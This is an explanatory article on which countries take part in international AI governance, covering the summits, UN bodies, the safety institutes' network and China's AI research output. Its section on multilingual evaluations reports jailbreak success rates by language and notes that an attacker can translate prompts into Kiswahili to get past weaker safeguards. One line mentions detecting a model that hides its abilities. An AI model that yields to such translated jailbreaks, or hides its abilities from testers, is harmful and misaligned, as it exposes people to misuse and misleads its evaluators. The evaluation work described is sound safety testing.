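# Global Representation in AI Governance: Engaging China, India, Japan and African Research Hubs on Future AI Risks

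## Who takes part in international discussions of AI risk

Global representation in AI governance concerns which countries and research communities help set the agenda, weigh the evidence and make decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), rather than merely attend the discussions. The subject became more important in diplomacy after governments began holding summits in 2023 on the dangers of the most capable systems. A few Western governments, companies and research groups had started these discussions, although much of the research and most of the people the technology will affect were elsewhere.

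The summits began with *future AI risks*, the severe harms that people expect from more capable AI, such as loss of human control, AI-aided weapons and large-scale cyberattack. The term excludes harms that are already common, such as discriminatory recruitment software or fraud using faked video, although the difference is partly one of degree. Most of the worry is about *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A Chinese-led group has defined the category in much the same way. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a team under Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, describes threats to strategic security, to international peace "and even human survival". Its examples include paralysed transport systems and autonomous weapons that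 go out of control and escalate a local conflict.

Such harms cross borders because companies train models in one country and people in many others use them. If a model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, neither the company nor its government can recall it. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI pointed out in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that regulators' powers stop at the border. A leading AI company often has more influence over how people use its models than most countries acting alone. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's team added that a regulatory gap in one country can become a risk for all, which they called the "barrel effect" because a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. These arguments don't prove that every country needs a seat in international discussions, but they explain why a government with no AI industry might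 want one.

### The forums

The oldest forums consist mostly of rich countries. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The OECD, a larger organisation of mostly high-income economies, issued its AI Principles in 2019. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists four developing countries that are OECD members (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) and five non-members that adhere to the principles (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay). Egypt is the only African country on either list. In 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which now includes a voluntary reporting scheme for developers of advanced AI. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea and Brazil in the G7's 2026 meeting as partners rather than members, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening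 US-China divide*.

The AI summit series gave future AI risks their own forum. The UK held the first meeting at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, and China signed the resulting declaration. Seoul hosted the second on 21–22 May 2024. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), sixteen developers of frontier models made safety commitments there. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) put attendance at 28 countries and the European Union. China attended but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. Its reasons seem unclear to outsiders, but Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* suggests it may have been reluctant to endorse a Western-centred view of AI governance.

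According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the UK refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The New Delhi summit, on 16–20 February 2026, was the first of the series held in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). By March, 92 countries had signed its declaration, according to Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish, writing for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. Geneva is due to host a summit on 21–22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, and the United Arab Emirates will host one in 2028.

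The New Delhi declaration has about three times as many signatories as there were countries at the Seoul summit. Over the same period, severe risk became one topic among many. RUSI judged that the Paris text made only a cursory allusion to Bletchley's aims, and "secure and trusted AI" is one of seven themes in the New Delhi declaration. Wider participation may partly explain this change, but its effect is hard to separate from that of US pressure. The focus on severe risk was already weakening in Paris, where the United States reportedly insisted that the statement leave out existential risk.

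A smaller group of governments works together on testing AI models. An *AI safety institute* is a government-backed body that tests these models and studies their risks. Ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate this work in the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The resulting network has members in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China and India are not members. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Trump administration had already made a similar change, turning the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,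 according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations. Its High-level Advisory Body, formed in October 2023, had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The UN has since established two institutions that the body proposed, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The Dialogue's first session, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

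The newest body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Ten are African and twelve are Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The car website Supercar Blondie gives a full list of names in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, and the list matches AsiaOne's regional totals. India is not on it, and neither is Japan or any other G7 member. Kenya is the only signatory that also belongs to the institutes' network.

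Most of these forums are *Track 1*, where officials talk to officials. *Track 2* dialogues are between experts without official authority. The main Track 2 dialogues on severe risks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior scientists met in Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024.

### Counting who is absent

The number that people quote most often is 118. In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI took seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked how many of them each of the 193 UN member states was party to. The sample consisted of:

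- the OECD and G20 principles of 2019
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the Bletchley Declaration of 2023
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration of 2024

Seven countries were party to all seven AI governance initiatives, and 118 were party to none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern Europe, but none of the 29 in the Western group. Nine of the 118 ranked among the top 60 AI nations, according to draft slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI.

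The seven countries with full marks are the members of the G7. This is hardly a finding, since one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers and no other country could have scored seven. The figure of 118 is more robust, though it too depends on the counting rules. States got no credit for belonging to the EU or the African Union. The count also excluded regional agreements and UN initiatives, such as the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, which has 194 member states.

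The figure of 118 also dates from 2024. Only 75 states were party to any of the seven initiatives, so if all 92 signatories of the New Delhi declaration are UN members, at least 17 of them must be among the 118 that were party to none. Including that declaration in the count would lower the figure.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's team at the World Internet Conference wrote that only six of 40 countries had signed all five key international AI safety declarations and initiatives. The figure comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a ranking by Zeng's own institutes in Beijing. The six are France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. "Signed" is not quite accurate, because only four of the five items are documents: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, and two texts from a separate summit series on military AI. The fifth is attendance at the first meeting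 of the safety institutes' network. Without that item, Germany and the Netherlands also qualify, which makes eight countries.

In the same table, China has two of the five (Bletchley and the 2023 text on military AI), India has two (Bletchley and Seoul), and South Africa has none. South Africa is the only African country among the 40, so the six-in-40 figure cannot measure African absence. The table also shows that China took part in all three dialogues between scientists, held in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, while India, Japan and South Africa took part in none.

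Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Poland, Portugal and Sweden are not marked as participants in the Bletchley or Seoul summits either, so limiting invitations also excludes rich countries. Exclusion disadvantages these seven less because they all belong to the OECD, while most African states have no comparable alternative forum.

### Three standards of representation

People who call a body unrepresentative may be applying different standards. Under one, every state has one vote, as in the UN General Assembly. Under another, seats are proportional to population, so that each person counts equally wherever they live. Under a third, seats depend on research or development capability, on the reasoning that those who build and study AI systems know most about the risks and would have to carry out the body's decisions.

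| Share of seats by | China | India | Japan | African states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice per state | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 28% |
| Population | 17% | 18% | 1.5% | 19% |
| Capability (AI safety papers) | 29% | 2.4% | 1.8% | below 4.4% (South Africa only) |

The top row shows shares of the 193 UN member states, 54 of which are African. The population shares are rounded UN estimates for 2025. The bottom row shows each country's share of the AI safety papers from the 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. China has 9,521 of these papers, the US 9,319, India 784 and Japan 604. South Africa has no separate count, but is one of 20 countries that together account for the remaining 1,456.

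In a body of 40 seats, the size of the UN Panel, the African states would hold eleven seats if every state had an equal voice, seven or eight if seats were allocated by population, and one at most, and probably none, if they were allocated by the paper count. China would hold a fifth of a seat with equal voices, about seven seats by population, and eleven or twelve by the paper count. India would do well only by population. Japan would get less than one seat under all three principles, even though it was party to all seven initiatives in the UN count and has all five items in the Beijing index. Wealth and alliances explain Japan's presence better than any of these principles.

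The capability row is the least reliable. Zeng's team used keywords and a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to find the papers, and the total includes many on privacy and data security, which have little to do with losing control of a frontier model. Counting patents instead of papers gives very different shares, with China holding 69.7% of AI patents and the US 14.2%, according to figures that Okolo and Raji cite.

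Existing forums do not follow any of these standards very consistently. The institutes' network tends to favour countries with greater AI capability, but it does not include China. The UN Panel is required to balance geographic representation, and its members serve as individuals. No forum on the list allocates seats to countries by population, the standard that would suit India best.

Counting seats is also a crude way to measure representation. The team at the World Internet Conference defined representativeness as countries at different stages of development and with diverse interests having a substantive part in setting the agenda, negotiating rules and writing standards. Okolo and Raji ask for much the same when they object to inviting countries to the sidelines of a meeting or to sign a text that others have finished. Under that definition, both headline counts overstate representation,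 because merely signing the Bletchley Declaration counts as much for a state as hosting the summit does for the British government.

### Why "non-Western" is a loose label

China, India, Japan and the African states often appear together as "non-Western" voices but have little else in common. Japan belongs to the G7, the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes. The UN classifies it under Asia and the Pacific, but it is not part of the Global South.

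China builds frontier models. Zeng's index, which was scored by a Chinese team, ranks it third of 40 for AI safety readiness (72.7 points), behind the US (76.0) and the UK (74.6). Whether China belongs to the Global South is disputed. Okolo and Raji prefer the term "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania with a history of economic marginalisation, but they still have to treat China as an exception when they describe how far the West dominates AI resources.

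India scores 27.5 on the same index, between Italy and Russia. It signed statements at the Bletchley and Seoul summits and hosted the summit in New Delhi. It does not belong to the institutes' network or WAICO.

Most African states have no group like the G7 to join and no frontier model to bargain with. They also don't act as a bloc. Ten of Africa's 54 states joined WAICO in July 2026, and one of them, Kenya, was still on the institutes' membership list a week later.

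## How wider participation could reduce AI risk

A country's participation in AI governance, such as attending a summit, lowers risk only if it leads somebody to act differently, for example if a developer takes more care or a tester finds a fault sooner. Advocates of wider participation have in mind at least five ways this could happen. They often treat the five as one argument, although each has its own premises and some apply to China but not to Kenya.

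There are five arguments for wider participation in AI governance: coverage (rules have to bind every capable developer), information (people in one place notice failures that people elsewhere miss), compliance (states keep rules they helped to write), race reduction (contact lowers the fear of rivals that makes developers hurry) and fairness (people who bear a risk should have a say in it).

Adan makes most of this argument in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, an essay that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published before the Bletchley summit of 2023. She thinks policymakers underestimate what they lose when rich countries talk only among themselves, though she grants that the reasons for doing so have merit. Small groups agree sooner. A few countries host nearly all the leading companies, so a deal among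 them might address most of the danger. Rules that these countries settle first can also spread to everyone else later.

### Coverage

If harm from a frontier model can cross borders and rules bind only those who accept them, one capable developer outside an agreement can undo much of what its members achieve. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls this perhaps the strongest argument for involving more countries. He compares AI to climate change and pandemics, where everyone's conduct matters, and to terrorism and cyberattack, where offenders can move or hide. Companies can also move to whichever country has the loosest rules.

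Suppose the world has ten AI developers, each with an independent 1% chance of a severe accident in any year. An agreement halves that chance for those who join. If *m* developers join, the chance of at least one severe accident in a year is 1 − 0.995^*m* × 0.99^(10 − *m*).

| Developers in the agreement | Chance of an accident in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 63% |
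| Seven | 6.3% | 48% |
| All ten | 4.9% | 39% |

Each developer that joins lowers the yearly figure by just under half a percentage point. If a country has no such developer, its government's signature doesn't change the figure. Coverage is therefore a good reason to include China, whose companies build frontier models, but the case for including Kenya has to depend on the other routes, at least for now.

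The example makes partial agreements look better because it assumes that the outsiders carry on as before. If the members' rules drive risky work to the three developers outside, and their yearly chance of an accident doubles to 2%, the total with seven members rises back to 9.1%, nearly as high as with no agreement.

It also assumes that the number of developers stays at ten. Adan expects that number to grow as development gets cheaper, know-how spreads and much of what a newcomer needs ends up free online. Her example is software for designing biological molecules, which needs comparatively little computing power. One country that fails to stop the publication of a tool useful for biological weapons could endanger all the others. This is a reason to include more countries as they acquire the capability, but not before, unless late entrants are harder to persuade.

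Chesterman himself questions who has the power to carry out an agreement. A small number of private firms in a few jurisdictions decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. In the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed to keeping their digital laws in line with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. He also recalls the long UN talks on autonomous weapons, where the more able a state was to deploy such weapons, the less willing it tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments. If AI follows that pattern, an agreement could have 150 members and still belong in the top row of the table.

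Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN advisory body that counted the 118 absent states, does not oppose inclusion, and he accepts that governments keep some control over the firms. American export controls on advanced chips have limited who can train frontier systems. Coverage therefore depends more on whether the few governments that host frontier developers join and enforce the rules at home than on how many other countries sign.

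### Information

People who know a language, a legal system or the local scams may notice failures that a developer's own staff would miss. The developer then has to hear about these failures and care enough to fix them. The best evidence that people with local knowledge notice such failures comes from the network of AI safety institutes.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in early 2025 by all the network's members except the United States. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to bypass the model's safeguards (*jailbreaking*), 148 concerned privacy, and violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property had 100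 each. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations.

Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages, and a third model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. People who knew the language then graded the answers again, and their grade replaced the model's where the two differed.

On average, the graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, including Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training data. The largest gaps were around 10–15%. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. But on privacy, English did about 8% worse than the best other language for one model and about 14% worse for the other.

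The individual language reports give better evidence on whether local knowledge matters. Kenya's team found that the automated grader had recorded no refusal for an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Canada's team, working on Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no legal sense in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. When Japan's team ran the jailbreaking prompts itself, the attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

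Japan's figures also show that an automated check can miss many unacceptable answers. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, human graders found 81 unacceptable answers from one model, and the automated grader had passed 40 of them. For the other model, it passed 19 of the 30 answers that the human graders found unacceptable. Across the languages, the human and automated graders usually disagreed because an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful material. A developer relying on the automated grader alone would have thought both models much safer in Japanese than they were.

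These faults matter outside the countries where researchers find them. If a safeguard fails in Kiswahili, an attacker anywhere can use a translation app to write prompts in Kiswahili and get past it.

The exercise was small, with two models, few human graders and, in most languages, a single run. Both models are well behind the current frontier. A later exercise, in July 2025, had less consistent results. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested AI agents, which are models that act through software tools instead of only answering questions. Two agents attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. They behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. One agent was safer in English but the other was not, and no language was consistently safer across the different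 kinds of task. With 156 tasks per language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) did find a gap between English and other languages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but gave 35 across the same prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (9.3% of 375). With only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could still be as high as about 4%. Software also did both the translating and the grading, an arrangement the institutes found unreliable.

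It is uncertain how much less safe models are outside English, and the gap probably varies by model. Automated grading had problems in both joint exercises. In the agent tests, the automated graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Translation and grading seem possible without wider representation. A company in California can hire Kiswahili speakers without giving Kenya a say, and the network tested Telugu and Hindi with no Indian institute among its members. Representation matters more for choosing what to test, because a contractor checks whatever the client has thought of. In the agent exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools they needed. Ten tasks is not many, but the other institutes had not supplied them.

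The sceptic's case is stronger on severity, because nearly all the harms in these tests are already common. Jailbreaking has an obvious link to severe misuse, such as help with a weapon, but nobody has shown that testing in more countries makes loss of control easier to detect.

### Compliance

Adan describes early inclusion as a kind of diplomatic capital. Governments that take part from the start feel some ownership of the result, and they can object to a clause before others have committed to it. She cites two deals led by major economies as warnings, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. In her account, both faltered because excluded countries came to distrust them.

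The examples are weaker than they look. Closed negotiations did provoke opposition in both cases, but the decisive opposition came from within the group of rich countries doing the negotiating. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

Some rules written by a small group of countries have also spread widely. Adan herself mentions the global minimum tax on companies, which began in the OECD and G20 and which more than 130 countries now support, and the EU's data protection law, which governments around the world have imitated. But Okolo and Raji collect criticisms of this "Brussels effect" from scholars who think European rules suit poorer countries badly, because their economies and social norms differ and their regulators have less capacity to enforce the rules. A country can copy a law and then be unable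 to apply it. If its officials had helped draft the law, they might have asked for something simpler.

Human rights law offers another possible model. Chesterman notes that its founders deliberately began with commitments that many countries could join because they required little, and the norms developed from there over the twentieth century. That took decades, which may be too slow for AI.

It is hard to test any of this on AI agreements because almost all of the global ones are non-binding. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the summits have no mechanism for tracking whether anyone keeps their commitments from one meeting to the next. Without such records, nobody can check whether governments that drafted a text keep to it better than those that signed it later. Even a clear difference would not prove that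 helping to draft the text caused it, because governments that help to write a rule often wanted it anyway and would probably have behaved well without it.

### Race reduction

A developer that expects its rivals to skip safety tests has a reason to skip its own. If contact between rivals convinces each that the other is being careful, both can slow down without fearing they will lose. Whether this works depends on what the developers want.

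Two developers each choose whether to test thoroughly or to rush. Each gets 3 points if both test and 1 point if both rush. A developer that tests while its rival rushes gets 0. The remaining payoff is the reward for rushing while the rival tests.

If the reward is 2, each developer does best by testing as long as it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test. Meetings that raised both developers' estimates from 40% to 60% would make them switch from rushing to testing. If the reward is 4 because the winner takes the market, rushing earns one point more than testing on average, whatever the developer believes about its rival. The two sides can then understand each other perfectly and still race. Only something that changes the rewards, such as inspections with penalties, would help.

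Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between companies and governments. Some fear surely comes from misreading the other side, which contact can correct. But contact can also backfire, because a laboratory that learns its rival is only a month behind has more reason to hurry than one that doesn't know how close its rival is.

This route again depends most on the countries with frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China. Countries without them can offer a neutral venue for talks or a tester that both sides trust, but they can't slow the AI race themselves.

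Adan also worries about rival blocs of countries. In 2023 she warned that if Western governments left the Global South out, China would fill the gap. She cited China's Belt and Road investments and a new AI study group among the BRICS countries. The founding of WAICO fits her prediction but doesn't prove that exclusion was the cause, since it came five months after the widely signed New Delhi declaration. A second organisation isn't necessarily a hostile one either. Kenya, for example, belongs to both WAICO and the institutes' network.

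### Fairness and what people want

If a company in one country releases a system that is good at producing misinformation, people can use it to mislead voters anywhere. Adan concludes that those voters' governments should have some say in the rules, despite the practical difficulties. This moral argument would hold even if consulting more countries made no difference to the risk.

Wider participation could reduce AI risk by changing the incentives of those who decide how much risk to take. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If an accident would harm people everywhere equally, and the American government counted only harm to its own residents, it would ignore 96% of the damage while its companies collected a large share of the profits. It would therefore accept too much risk. Giving the other 96% of people a say should make decisions more cautious.

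That conclusion only follows if the other 96% want more caution. Poll results are mixed. Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) found that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous about it.

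| | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | AI products make me excited |
|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | 83% |
| Malaysia | 70% | 70% |
| Average of 32 countries | 55% | 51% |
| Western Europe | 44% | 38% |
| United States | 38% | 33% |

On these numbers, a body with seats in proportion to population might well be less cautious than one run by Americans, though there are reasons to be careful about that conclusion. Ipsos asked about products and services, which most people will take to mean chatbots and shopping apps rather than severe accidents. It also used an online panel, which cannot reach people who are offline. That is most people in Africa, where Okolo and Raji give an internet penetration rate of 37%. And Ipsos found that many of the people who are excited about AI are also nervous about it.

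According to The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, 79% of Chinese respondents thought AI development should pause, compared with 68% in France. If both this figure and the Ipsos one are roughly right, most people in China like AI products but also want development to pause, which is odd but possible. The French respondents were thinking of jobs and surveillance, so supporting a pause is not the same as worrying about losing control of AI.

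Two other polls do not fit neatly with the contrast between a cautious West and an eager Global South. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports on a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Japan, Nigeria and South Africa. Just over a third named AI development among their main worries for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found that more people were concerned than excited about the use of AI, and that more trusted their own country or the EU to regulate it than trusted the United States or China.

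Pew's finding on trust directly supports the fairness argument, since people seem to want their own government involved, but it does not show what they would want that government to do. Poorer countries also lose out if caution delays useful medical or teaching tools, and a fair process would have to consider that too. Fairness is a sound reason for inclusion, but its effect on severe risk is the least predictable of the five.

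### Do small groups act faster?

Smaller groups usually reach agreement sooner, and the accident example shows how much that head start is worth. If seven developers could start following the rules today, but an agreement among all ten would take three years to negotiate, then over a decade the smaller agreement would cover seven developers for ten years and the larger one would cover ten developers for seven. Both provide 70 developer-years of extra care, so the chance of an accident over the decade is 48% either way. If the wider talks take longer than three years, the smaller agreement results in a lower chance of an accident.

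Stricter rules can also make up for narrower participation. If the seven agree on rules that cut their risk by three-quarters instead of half, the yearly chance of an accident falls to 4.7%, slightly lower than if all ten followed the weaker rules.

The seven could start now and admit the other three later, which would be better than either alternative if the three were willing to join. Adan thinks an early deal may contain features that deter them, but many latecomers joined the minimum tax. In his review of Maas's book, Chesterman describes a similar disagreement about arms control. Maas is willing to let small, informal groups of like-minded states set norms that others adopt later. Chesterman objects that this also takes time. He thinks major changes to international institutions need a crisis, as the League of Nations needed the First World War, although he acknowledges that governments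 acted quickly on the ozone layer.

The need for speed justifies keeping a group small, but not limiting it to allies. The G7 is small but excludes China, so its membership is poorly chosen if the aim is to cover more of the risk. A group of four or five governments that included both the United States and China would be even smaller and cover more of the risk, though getting those two to agree might take up all the time saved.

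### Do more voices dilute attention to severe risks?

The shift of agenda in New Delhi is some evidence that they do. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's 2024 AI strategy as sorting the dangers into environmental harm, faults such as bias and poor data protection, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. Their summary has no category for losing control of an advanced system. A forum that gives each of these subjects equal time will spend less time on catastrophe.

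But a narrower membership would not necessarily keep severe risks at the top of the agenda either, as the American stance in Paris showed. Researchers are also divided. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most did not name existential threats. The question was open-ended, so it measured what came to mind first, and someone who answered "misinformation" may still favour strict testing of frontier models.

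Organisers can limit dilution by giving different jobs to different bodies. A summit of a hundred governments is a bad place to discuss how to detect a model that hides its abilities, but a technical network with a fixed remit can admit more members without changing its subject. Some work also serves both agendas. When Kenya tests whether a model resists jailbreaking in Kiswahili, it helps protect Kenyans from fraud and close a gap that someone might use to cause far greater harm.

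Adan also warns that if rich countries talk mainly about stopping the spread of AI, governments that hope to develop with its help will suspect that the rules are there to hold them back. Rich countries may need to spend part of the agenda on access to AI to win these governments' support on severe risks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what these governments can contribute, which is often very little coverage but rather more information.

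### Seats without influence

The objection that supporters of inclusion take most seriously is that participation can be worthless or even harmful. A government that signs a text it did not help shape makes the text look more widely agreed than it is, and may then find it awkward to complain. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" at the AI summits, in which organisers invite civil society groups to speak but exclude them from setting the agenda. In New Delhi, the official programme included sessions by such groups, but organisers barred them from attending on the day the prime minister spoke.

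The joint tests give a more exact measure of influence because the reports on them record who did what. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists each member's role in the three exercises that the institutes' network has published. Its lead author, Sumaya Nur Adan, also wrote the GovAI essay. In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya graded Kiswahili answers in the multilingual tests and then moved up to writing tasks in the agent tests, but the reports don't record it running a model in either.

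Lack of money doesn't fully explain why Kenya has no recorded model runs, since Canada has none either. Both countries may also have preferred the work they did, and the missing records don't prove that neither ran models. Still, of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the agent tests without leading them, only Kenya's did not run models. Kenya could add a fraud task to the exercise but, on the published evidence, could not decide how to score it or repeat the test on a newer model.

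Based on their criticism, Adan and colleagues propose conditions that the organisers of a joint test could meet, and they check Kenya's role in the agent exercise against each one.

| What a participant should have | Kenya in the 2025 agent tests |
|---|---|
| Leadership of at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring | Partly: wrote tasks but did not set the scoring |
| Its own access to models and computing power | No record of it |
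| Written access terms that last several years | None in the published reports |
| Tasks that match local risks, and automated graders that work in the local language | Partly: local tasks, but unreliable grading in Kiswahili |
| Freedom to publish separately and to reuse the data and tools | Partly: co-authorship, but no documented right to reuse anything |

These demands are modest, and none involves giving every state a vote. They would matter most for the information route, where an institute that can rerun a test on each new model is much more useful than one that grades a batch of answers once. But the institutes in charge would have to give up some comparability, because joint tests are meant to score all answers in the same way, and results are hard to combine when institutes write their own scoring rules.

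## How far China leads in AI research

The coverage argument for including China depends on its laboratories being at or near the front of the field. Many commentators go further and call China the scientific leader in AI. That claim is hard to judge as a whole because a country can publish the most papers without writing the most useful ones, or train the most researchers without building the best models.

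### Papers and citations

China publishes more AI papers than any other country. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Chinese institutions produced 17.8% of the roughly 258,000 AI papers published in 2024. Europe as a whole produced 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%.

People still quote a Chinese share of 23.2%, the 2023 figure from the previous edition. China's output probably did not fall between 2023 and 2024. The compilers could not identify a country for 39% of the 2024 papers, a sharp rise from the year before that probably reflects changes in the underlying records. Without those papers, China's share is 29% and the United States' is 12%. The count covers only papers in English, so it misses work that Chinese researchers publish in Chinese.

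Citations give some idea of which papers other researchers use. Chinese papers received 20.6% of AI citations in 2024, European papers 19.5% and American papers 12.6%. Dividing each region's share of citations by its share of papers shows that the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese paper. The average European paper received about as many as the average American one.

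The United States also leads among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, but by much less than it used to.

| Papers among the year's 100 most cited | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

The list for 2024 can still change as citations accumulate. Hong Kong has a separate entry, with 15 papers that year, so the combined total for mainland China and Hong Kong may already exceed the American one. That depends on how many of the 15 also have mainland authors, because a paper with authors in several countries counts once for each, and those papers are already in the mainland's total.

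Some of the American decline may be due to secrecy, since discoveries that American companies keep to themselves don't appear in any of these counts. Companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, while their share of important new models kept growing.

Stanford HAI also counts papers on "responsible AI" at selected conferences, a category closer to AI risk. It includes work on bias, how models reach their answers, and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports that Chinese institutions had 812 of these papers in 2025 and American institutions had 394. The United States led 788 to 322 in 2024 and is still ahead in total for 2019–2025.

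That reversal is suspiciously large. The American count fell by exactly half in a year when the main conferences were growing, so a change in how the compilers found or classified papers may explain part of it. In Zeng's index, the two countries were almost level on AI safety papers. Both counts are good evidence that China has a large safety research community. But they mix severe risks with more ordinary problems, so they are weak evidence of how much of that community works on the risk of losing control of AI.

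### Patents and software

China's lead is largest in patents. It had 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, while the United States had 12.1%, down from 42.8% in 2015. The 69.7% that Okolo and Raji cite is China's share for 2023. South Korea has the most AI patents per 100,000 people, at 14.3, compared with 7.0 in China and 4.7 in the United States.

A common objection is that later inventors make little use of Chinese patents. Patent filings list earlier patents on related inventions, and Stanford HAI found that 52% of citations to AI patents went to American ones and 30% to Chinese ones. It contrasts the 52% with America's 12% share of patents, but that share is for 2024 alone. The citations are to patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and America's share was several times larger in some of those years.

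Comparing patents of the same age is fairer. Ten years after publication, about 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations, compared with 19% of American ones. Even this comparison somewhat favours the United States, because American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier patents they know about, and inventors in every country mostly cite their compatriots.

Researchers at Stanford disagree about whether China or America learns more from the other. Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones much less. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* concludes that China still learns more from America than the reverse. It also found that private Chinese firms cite patents from universities and state-owned companies slightly more than patents from other private firms, which is a reason not to dismiss the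 state sector's patents as padding.

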